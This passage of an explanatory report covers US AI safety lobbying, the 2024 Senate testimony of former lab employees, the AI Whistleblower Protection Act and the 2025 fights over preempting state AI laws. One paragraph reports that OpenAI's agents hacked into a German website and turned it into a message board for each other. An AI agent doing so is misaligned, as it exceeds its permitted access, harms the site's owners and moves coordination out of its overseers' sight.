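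The network grew to 25 colleges. The group was also trying to recruit through the national associations of social workers, teachers, psychologists and firefighters. It hoped to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in autumn 2025, but it ran out of money first.

ControlAI relies more on messages that people send to their representatives through its website. By January 2026, about 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had sent more than 160,000 messages, according to Andrea. That is about five per person, so offices have heard from fewer constituents than the message total might suggest. ControlAI's page about the United States now lists more than 195,000 messages to elected officials, but doesn't make clear whether that total still includes Britain. ControlAI also has local volunteer chapters.

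Messages like these usually go to a legislative correspondent, and offices tend to give form letters less weight than personal letters or visits. Many form letters together can still persuade a member that voters care about an issue, which a Washington lobbyist cannot easily do. The students had the advantage of meeting the staff who work on bills, but there were far fewer students than people sending messages.

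### Lobbying disclosures

Federal law also requires organisations that lobby Congress above a certain threshold to file a report every quarter. They list the bills and issues they worked on, their lobbyists, and the government posts those lobbyists used to hold. They also estimate, to the nearest $10,000, what they spent or what a client paid them. Organisations fill in the reports themselves, but the law sets penalties for violations. They must name the chamber or agency they lobbied, but they do not have to say whom they met there or whether they supported or opposed a bill.

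The sums for safety groups vary widely:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation had spent $2.81 million since April 2024 by the time it hired another lobbying firm in January 2026, according to Legis1, a website that follows lobbying. Of its earlier firms, Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid had received the most, at $600,000.
- The Future of Life Institute's filings come to about $450,000 through March 2026, by the count in Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. It hired the law firm Dentons.
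- The AI Policy Network, which began federal lobbying in 2025, reported $124,000 for its in-house work in the third quarter of that year and $264,000 for the year up to then, according to Legis1. Its outside firm, Skyline Capitol, reported another $85,000. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* puts Skyline's total at $130,000 over four filings.
- Encode reported $90,000 across three filings, according to Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*. In its own filing, Encode AI describes its work as advocacy for "commonsense, bipartisan" AI policy.
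- The American Security Fund, a non-profit that lobbies on AI safety and biosecurity, paid its lobbying firm $30,000 in the second quarter of 2026, as Allegiance Strategies (2026) reported.

These sums are rough. An organisation that reports its own spending should include what it pays outside firms, so adding the firms' reports may count the same money twice. Filers can also choose between three accounting methods, which use different legal definitions of lobbying. But under any of these methods, safety groups would still have spent less than the largest companies. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

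Much of the money pays for people who already know Congress. All seven lobbyists in the AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter had served or worked there. Two were former Republican congressmen, Chris Stewart of Utah and Drew Ferguson of Georgia. Three had worked for Republican members and two for Democrats, one of them as Blumenthal's deputy chief of staff. According to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation*, one of that group's lobbyists had been chief of staff to Senator Klobuchar. The Center for AI Policy's lobbyists included a former chief of staff to two Republican congressmen and a former Rules Committee staffer, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*. ControlAI has taken the opposite approach. Its staff had no political contacts and at most a few years' experience in policy, and they get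 meetings by writing to strangers.

The filings are most useful for showing what the groups work on, and some work on more than frontier AI. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter, the AI Policy Network listed bills on evaluating dangerous AI and protecting whistleblowers, funding for CAISI and for research on controlling AI, and seven bills on trade and related matters, most of them about chips and export controls. By the second quarter it had added the annual defence bills and a bill on reporting AI incidents. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists the defence bill, several bills on chips, one on AI's effect on jobs, and the GUARD Act, which concerns children's use of chatbots.

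According to its filings, the AI Policy Network told Congress about "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". In April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee invited the group's head of government affairs, Mark Beall, to a roundtable on AI. He instead warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not deal with key national security concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he did not think AI would kill everyone, but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

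A lobbying firm may list many bills without having done much work on any of them. For the second quarter of 2026, Allegiance Strategies still listed the 2023 bill by Thune and Klobuchar, which had expired 15 months before the quarter began, and several others from the same Congress. The firm had given the same list in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) that April, and probably copied it from one quarter to the next.

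The filings can also leave out important work. The AI Policy Network's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* covers the month when the Great American AI Act draft came out, but does not mention the draft. The group may not have lobbied on it, or may have reported that work under "issues related to artificial intelligence policy", a phrase that appears in most parts of the report. A discussion draft has no bill number, so a group can influence one with little public record of its work.

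## Testimony from former lab employees and the AI whistleblower bill, 2024 to 2026

Lobbyists for safety groups seldom know first-hand what happens inside an AI company, and in early 2024 many current and former employees, who did know, were not free to talk about it.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI expected departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison 2024).

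Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He admitted the clause existed, but said he had not known about it and was embarrassed. Within days the company promised former staff that it would not cancel their equity whether or not they had signed, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). But the threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because no employee could be sure that the company wouldn't.

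In June, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public. They asked the companies for four promises:

- Not to enforce agreements that bar criticism about risks, or punish critics through their equity.
- To set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- To let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
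- Not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

They also explained that existing law was not enough, because ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity and many of the dangers that worried them involved none. No federal statute required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, so an employee who revealed that a company had skipped such a test might be reporting something legal.

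The exit agreements were easier to challenge because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. In July, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to enforce those rules, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They also gave their letter to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned against restrictive agreements for over a decade. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that OpenAI's contracts might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators.

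A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, asked OpenAI how it handled whistleblowers and safety reviews. They wanted to know whether the federal government needed to intervene, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024).

### The hearing of 17 September 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee, which had questioned Altman in 2023, later invited testimony from four people who had worked at AI companies or helped oversee one. Hawley said they had less financial interest than the executives in giving an optimistic account.

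Helen Toner served on OpenAI's non-profit board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) argued that outsiders' biggest mistake was to treat human-level AI as science fiction or marketing. She said that many people at the leading companies expected to build it within 10 or 20 years, some within one to three, and that many of them also thought it could be extremely dangerous. She added that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

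Blumenthal asked Toner what she had in mind. She was bound by confidentiality and kept to two cases that journalists had already reported. In the first, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve releases, but Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Later, OpenAI launched its GPT-4o voice assistant the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and staff complained that the company had not been able to fully carry out its safety commitments before the launch.

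Hawley then read out Altman's 2023 statement to the subcommittee about OpenAI's extensive testing and outside reviews, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said one could accurately describe the company's work that way. But a company can keep a promise to test and still bring in its safety team two weeks before a launch, so she wanted to know how much testing was enough and who decided. Her answer is a good argument for specific rules, because a developer could truthfully claim to meet a vague one.

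William Saunders researched how to control advanced AI at OpenAI for three years. His team's leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources, and the team no longer existed. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told senators that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI's newest system could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, which was a step toward the help for non-experts that Amodei had predicted in 2023.

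Saunders said that OpenAI often chose a launch date first and then fitted safety work around it. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. He asked Congress to require outside testing before and after release, and to create an independent oversight body like the one in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework.

Margaret Mitchell, who had founded Google's Ethical AI team, described a similar problem with incentives. She said employees earned promotions by launching products, and nobody could prove that a harm they had prevented would otherwise have happened. In *Oversight of AI*, Mitchell (2024) wanted developers to document their training data and the harms they could foresee, and the government to fund research on how training data shapes a model's behaviour.

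David Evan Harris had worked on Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams, both of which Meta had since disbanded. He told the subcommittee that people in at least two of the biggest technology companies compared regulators to a bear chasing a group of runners. In their comparison, the bear eats the slowest runner, so a company only needs to be a little more responsible than its worst competitor.

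Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, asked for liability and for hard-to-remove labels on AI-generated content. He also endorsed licensing and opposed any exemption for models with open weights. He warned that company lobbyists arrive at the last minute and change "shall" to "may", which makes a legal duty voluntary. He had seen this happen to bills in California.

Harris worked mainly on bias and deepfakes, but he had attended conferences that Stuart Russell ran for researchers who feared human extinction. He found that he agreed with them on almost all policy, because they also wanted licensing, liability and registration. Mitchell doubted that "human-level intelligence" was meaningful, but she also thought that present and catastrophic risks had largely the same solutions. Safety groups could therefore hope for allies well outside their movement, though those allies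 might disagree with them about which dangers developers must test for.

Most of the other senators asked about subjects they were already working on. Amy Klobuchar asked about election deepfakes and payment for journalists, Marsha Blackburn asked about online privacy, and John Kennedy asked whether a chatbot should have to identify itself. Dick Durbin asked whether the government had enough expertise to regulate the industry. Alex Padilla came closest to frontier safety when he asked about the AI Safety Institute's new agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Toner and Mitchell welcomed the agreements but had not seen the details.

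Blumenthal asked what whistleblowers needed, and the Tech Policy Press transcript records three answers. Saunders wanted employees to know whom in government to contact and to have legal protection when they reported risks to society, not only crimes. Mitchell said that a person considering speaking out faced a rich company's lawyers alone, and she imagined an agency that person could call with a hypothetical question. Toner pointed out that employees had to guess whether a concern about AI was financial enough to qualify for SEC protection. Blumenthal called this "a very important point" and agreed that failing to build safety controls might be harmful without being illegal.

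He also told the witnesses that the text of a bill based on his and Hawley's framework would be ready "very, very shortly". The two senators never introduced it, but another bill did include the point about whistleblowers.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced that bill, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with fellow Republicans Blackburn and Hawley and Democrats Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz. Elissa Slotkin, also a Democrat, joined later, according to BillTrack50. Blackburn, Hawley and Klobuchar had all questioned the witnesses in September 2024, so the hearing may have helped win sponsors. Grassley was already interested in the issue, having written to Altman six weeks before the hearing.

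The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors of almost any business, not only frontier developers. One of the two kinds of disclosure it would cover concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let somebody steal a system at or beyond the state of the art. Saunders's account of GPT-4 would have fitted that definition well.

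The other kind concerns an "AI violation", which could be a breach of any federal law in the development or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Because such a failure need not be illegal, the definition closes the gap that the open letter and Toner had described. A worker who turned out to be wrong would still be protected if the belief was reasonable. Luskin stresses in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law.

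The bill would protect workers who reported their concerns to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect workers who told their supervisor, or someone else at the company who they reasonably believed could investigate or fix the problem. People who testified or helped with an official investigation would be protected as well. The bill would not protect anyone who went to a journalist, posted on social media or told an outside researcher.

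No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a worker into private arbitration before she sought help from the government or a court. Under the bill, OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have stopped a former employee from warning a senator. But a company could still use a contract to forbid public criticism, the practice that caused the outcry in 2024. The bill falls short of the open letter, whose signatories wanted a right to go public if other channels failed.

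### One engineer's report, before and after the bill

Suppose an engineer finds a week before a launch that a new model is surprisingly good at helping with one step in growing a dangerous virus. Nobody has tested how far that help goes. Her manager says the launch date is fixed, so she writes to a senator, and the company fires her.

She is in a weak position under current federal law, because nothing required the company to run the test and most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. The SEC's rules might help her if the company had misled investors about its testing. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who work on catastrophic risks, but she might have a different job or live in another state. Her contract may also require private arbitration of any dispute.

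Under the bill, both her complaint to the manager and her letter to the senator would qualify for protection if she reasonably believed that the company was ignoring a substantial and specific danger. Her early finding about the virus would help her show this a great deal. If she had only thought that the launch left too little time for testing, the company could argue that she had not identified a specific danger. This is a weakness in the bill, because an employee who complains about a missing test often cannot say what it would have found.

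An employee fired after making a report would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill borrows its procedure from a law that protects airline workers, so she would probably have only 90 days to file. She would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

That rule partly addresses Mitchell's objection, in her written testimony, that existing protections were "virtually meaningless" because a company could so easily retaliate and give some other reason. Under the bill, the company would have to meet a demanding standard of proof for the reason it gave.

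If the department had not made a final decision after 180 days, and the engineer had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. If she had lost a year's pay at $300,000, the doubled pay would be $600,000 before interest. The bill does not mention equity, which can be worth far more than salary at these companies, but a court could include it under compensation or "any other appropriate remedy".

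The company could launch the model in the meantime. The senator could ask questions in public or press for a hearing, but could not order a test.

### Support, objections and a stalled bill

Safety groups and whistleblower organisations support the bill. In a 2025 release from Senator Chris Coons's office, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that it would stop fear of retaliation from silencing employees. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an announcement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups later wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. The groups included the National Whistleblower Center, the Secure AI Project and the National Employment Law Project.

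An employer could fairly object that the bill is vague. It does not define an appropriate response to a danger, and its definition of AI is broad enough to cover hospitals, banks and carmakers. An employee who lost an ordinary argument about a product's safety might claim protection from later discipline. But the vagueness would do limited harm, because a worker who won a claim could recover a job and money but could not block a product.

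The stronger objection is that the bill does too little. Saunders and Mitchell had both wanted an office that employees could call, but the bill does not create one, and no federal regulator of frontier AI exists to receive their reports. CAISI can test models but cannot punish a developer. Toner had told the senators that whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules", meaning that employees need it because so few rules apply to AI. Their reports would also achieve more if an official had a duty to act on them.

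Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate referred the bill to Cassidy's committee, so Grassley cannot schedule the markup himself. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) still listed that referral, made on the day the bill was introduced, as the latest action. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), dated August, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexual images published without consent. The whistleblower bill had not become law by early December, and it will expire on 3 January 2027.

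Senators also heard from former insiders about social media companies. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, testified about the company's dealings with China. Meta had already won an arbitration order that stopped her from promoting her memoir. Hawley complained that the company had "stopped at absolutely nothing" to prevent her testimony, according to Tech Policy Press.

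That September, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to the subcommittee that had heard Toner and Saunders. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025) lists their subject as allegations that Meta had buried research on child safety. These hearings gave senators more reason to distrust companies' assurances but no new information about frontier models.

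### The warnings of September 2026

The next insiders to get Congress's attention used social media. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that those who develop AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He had worked on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and his post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity to leave.

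Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him while still working there. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers thought their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within the next few years. Current and former OpenAI employees also raised concerns publicly that week.

These were sincere forecasts by well-informed people, but none revealed a specific hidden danger. Grassley's bill would have done little for Coxon, who made a general prediction in public rather than reporting a specific danger to an official.

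Four days earlier, Reuters had revealed an incident much closer to the kind the bill was meant to cover. In May, OpenAI's agents had hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) recounted that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. An employee who told Congress about the hack could have had a strong claim to protection under the bill.

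Dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action after Coxon's post, as Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported. Most of the bills they promoted were not new:

- Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their 2025 bill to create a federal programme for testing advanced AI.
- Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, already had a bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch". Lieu pushed it hard, while Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence.
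- Trahan and Obernolte promoted the FRONTIER Act.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They had announced it before Coxon resigned, so his warning gave it publicity but did not cause it.

The effect of the employees' warnings is hard to separate from that of the incidents. In the letter that Solender obtained, Hawley and Blumenthal based their case on AI agents that had hacked into public websites, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Some senators were already negotiating a frontier AI bill. The employees probably did more to make the subject urgent than to change anyone's policy.

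Safety groups tried to use the moment. In an opinion article for Fortune on 17 September, Carson (2026) urged Congress to listen to the people building the most powerful AI before it was too late. Others distrusted the companies' motives. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies stood to gain, since both were also trying to shape the rules. That is a reasonable question about a company's proposals, but a weak objection to Coxon, who had given something up to say what he thought.

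The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The lawmaker still supported Senator Ruben Gallego's proposal for a special bipartisan committee on AI, because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn the subject.

Republican leaders were the larger obstacle. Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and the House had only four working days left before the election. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. He also rejected calls for a slowdown and attacked Anthropic, according to Kahn's *Push for AI regulation mounts as talk of AI's "existential" risks go mainstream* (2026). By then, many Democrats were describing AI legislation as a job for 2027, if they won at least one chamber.

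## After the 2024 election: smaller requests and the fight against preemption

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress from January 2025, and Donald Trump returned to the presidency that month. He quickly revoked several of President Biden's directives on AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). One of them was the October 2023 order that had supplied the compute threshold for Romney's framework. Ted Cruz, who had tried to remove the AI Safety Institute from the Senate's 2024 bill, now chaired the Commerce Committee. The Center for AI Policy had hoped the new Congress would build on Romney's bill. Instead, several safety groups spent much of 2025 trying to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws.

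### A shorter list of requests

The Center for AI Policy had started asking for less before the election. In July 2024, three months after launching its first model bill, it offered Congress three short proposals, none involving a permit, in *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024). They covered cybersecurity standards for AI companies, emergency planning, and protection and possibly payment for whistleblowers. The group explained that an election year left little time for major legislation, and cited deepfakes and fraud as examples of urgent problems.

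It published a second list, *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), on the day after Trump's inauguration:

- Congress should protect employees who report that an AI company has broken the law, failed to keep its public safety commitments or created a model that could cause critical harm.
- Congress should set up programmes where AI companies and security researchers discuss good practice. Companies should also have to report cybersecurity incidents to the government.
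- The government should prepare for the day when a model's built-in safeguards fail, as it prepares for natural disasters. Companies training the most powerful models should have to write basic safety plans and share them with the government. Ideally, outsiders would check whether the companies followed them.

The cybersecurity request had weakened from meeting a standard to discussing good practice. But the safety plans were a real duty for frontier developers, so the group did not retreat on everything after Trump won. It had made its biggest cut before the election, between April and July 2024, when it went from proposing a new agency and four kinds of permit to three modest proposals. It also continued to make the larger request, publishing a revised model bill in April 2025. A congressional office that found the bill too ambitious could still take up one item from the short list.

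The whistleblower request came closest to success, because Grassley, who was already working on the subject, introduced his bill four months later. Unlike the group's proposal, the bill would not protect someone who reported only a broken promise.

State lawmakers also scaled back their proposals. After California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, sponsors of new bills in California, New York and Michigan left out its most controversial parts, such as liability for developers. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) explains that they concentrated on making developers publish their safety plans. Safety groups had little prospect of a federal law, so these bills were their best chance of binding rules for frontier developers. In May 2025 House Republicans moved to make such state rules unenforceable for ten years.

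### The moratorium in the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2024. House Republicans put one in Trump's main tax and spending bill, inside a section that gave the Commerce Department money to modernise federal computer systems. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems sold across state lines, with limited exceptions, according to DLA Piper. Late changes exempted laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

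The moratorium covered existing laws as well as new ones. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more were under consideration. The moratorium contained no federal rules to replace the state laws.

Supporters argued that companies, especially small ones, could not cope with 50 different sets of rules, and that a pause would give Congress time to write its own. Thierer told a House subcommittee that "costly, contradictory regulation" would wipe out small innovators (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, 2025). The measure was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025).

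A patchwork of laws causes real problems, but they don't explain why Congress had to act before it had a replacement ready. The LessWrong essay *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* pointed out that if Congress can stop states from enforcing laws they have already passed, it can wait to see which ones cause trouble and override those later.

To get the moratorium past the Senate's Byrd rule, Cruz made it a condition of federal broadband money. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to qualify for a share of $500 million in new funds. The Senate parliamentarian eventually accepted a version of this. Opponents warned that the text also endangered the $42.5 billion Congress had already provided for the same broadband programme. In a June statement, Encode AI (2025) argued that a state accepting any of the new money would put its whole share of the existing money at risk.

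The two readings would have affected states very differently. Divided equally among 50 states, the new money came to $10 million each and the old money to $850 million each. A large state could easily refuse $10 million to keep its AI laws, so under the first reading California could probably have gone ahead with its frontier AI bill. Under the second, keeping such laws would have meant giving up a great deal of money, both for California and for poorer rural states whose Republican governors wanted the broadband.

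### The campaign and the 99–1 vote

Opposition came from several directions:

- Forty state attorneys general wrote that the ban would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose 10-Year AI Regulation Ban* (2025).
- Seventeen Republican governors opposed it. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led their letter, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.
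- A letter from state legislators had 260 signatures, from 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, as MacKenzie recorded in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*.
- Child-safety groups joined Encode in a letter that Common Sense Media (2025) published in May with 77 organisations behind it. By late June the coalition had more than 140.
- Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, led another coalition of more than 140 groups. Its campaigns prompted over 100,000 people to contact Congress about AI.

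These totals can't be added together, because some groups probably joined more than one coalition.

Conservative activists campaigned separately. Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's programme and asked viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. He also texted Trump advice to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press report *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). Many of these conservatives distrusted technology companies because they believed social media firms had suppressed their speech during the pandemic.

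The most important senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. On 21 May, before the House voted, she objected that the moratorium would override a Tennessee law protecting artists from deepfakes. On 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including ones on children's safety. But companies could still have challenged an exempt law in court for burdening them too heavily. Opponents called this a loophole that would end Tennessee's protections for children and artists, as Axios recounted in *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

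Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day. She then joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in proposing to strike the whole section. Early on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

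The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Neil Chilson, the critic of the 2024 model bill, said senators had arranged a nearly unanimous vote to save face once they knew the moratorium would fail. The outcome had depended on a few Republicans, because the 47 members of the Democratic caucus needed only four of them to strike the section. Republican leaders also had few votes to spare on the budget bill itself, which later passed the Senate only when Vice President J. D. Vance broke a tie.

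### What the safety groups contributed

Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode did much of the organising. Both helped set up the state legislators' letter, along with Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Americans for Responsible Innovation also helped assemble a coalition of over 130 groups, gather 25,000 petitions and hold a press conference for Republican state lawmakers days before the vote. MacKenzie listed this work in the group's own statement, *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*. Encode worked with Demand Progress to track how senators planned to vote.

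The press conference and the legislators' letter were well aimed, because they showed Republican senators that Republicans in their own states objected. But the governors and attorneys general had their own reasons to defend state power, and conservative activists had direct access to Trump. Blackburn had already objected by the day the first child-safety letter came out. She publicly shared the coalition's letter on 28 June, then made a deal with Cruz the next day, so the letter alone did not decide her position. One of Bannon's colleagues credited his programme with persuading her to abandon the deal. Axios gave more weight to the groups that attacked the loophole, and both accounts could be partly right.

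Safety groups seldom mentioned catastrophe in this fight. Brad Carson, the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, spoke about children, artists and consumers. The letter from Encode's coalition listed whistleblower protections among the laws at risk but was mostly about children. The LessWrong essay, whose author worries mainly about catastrophic risk, welcomed the result but called the debate "a terrible bit of discourse" because neither side had offered a plan for governing advanced AI. It treated this as acceptable when opposing a bad bill, since people can reject the same bill for different reasons. To pass a bill, though, a group needs its allies to agree on what the law should do.

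### The defence bill

Supporters of preemption immediately said they would try again. In Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that the fight would continue. Later in July, the administration published an AI Action Plan that would let the White House budget office limit a state's AI funding because of its regulations. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised this provision but welcomed the plan's proposals on responding to AI incidents and testing models for weaknesses.

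In November, House majority leader Steve Scalise said that Republicans were considering using the annual defence bill to preempt state AI laws. Trump publicly urged Congress to put a federal standard in that bill or pass one separately. Scalise and Sacks led the effort, which aimed to head off regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

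Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it without Democrats. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called preemption "a poison pill" and promised to block it, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*. On 20 November Senator Markey's office (2025) released his letter asking all Senate Democrats to oppose the defence bill.

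The outside coalition also mobilised again. More than 250 organisations signed a letter coordinated by Demand Progress, and over 290 state lawmakers signed another. Faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers sent their own, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that Republicans were still looking at other places, Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

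There was no vote this time, so it is harder to tell what stopped the measure. The 60-vote rule would probably have been enough to block it if Democrats had stayed united. The letters may have helped keep them united and reminded Republicans of the summer's revolt. Safety groups deserve less credit here than in July, when Senate rules were against them.

### The order of 11 December

Nine days after Scalise gave up on the defence bill, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The text, published as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), used several methods:

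- The Attorney General would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States with laws on that list would lose access to some leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
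- White House advisers would draft a law for Congress that preempted state laws at odds with the administration's policy.

The money at stake was much larger than Cruz's $500 million. States and territories expected to have about $21 billion left after paying for their broadband projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise: No AI Moratorium in National Defense Authorization Act*.

Under the order, the proposed law would not preempt state rules on child safety, data centres or a state government's own use of AI. These exceptions would have met some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium, and they could have led child-safety groups to leave the coalition. The order did not exempt laws on frontier models. A federal disclosure standard could have displaced laws like the one California had just passed, which requires developers to publish their safety plans. Safety groups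 therefore risked losing their most useful allies while the state laws they cared about most could still be preempted.

But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court, and an agency can override state law only if Congress has authorized it to. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has opposed each federal move towards preemption since that December, makes this argument in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

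The order did not stop states from pursuing AI laws. Six months later, state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the year before, according to a Future of Privacy Forum count reported in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). The order also called for the administration to work with Congress on a national standard, which gave the industry and the White House a reason to keep bargaining in Congress. In 2026, lawmakers began to pair preemption with federal rules for frontier developers.

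### The end of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money.

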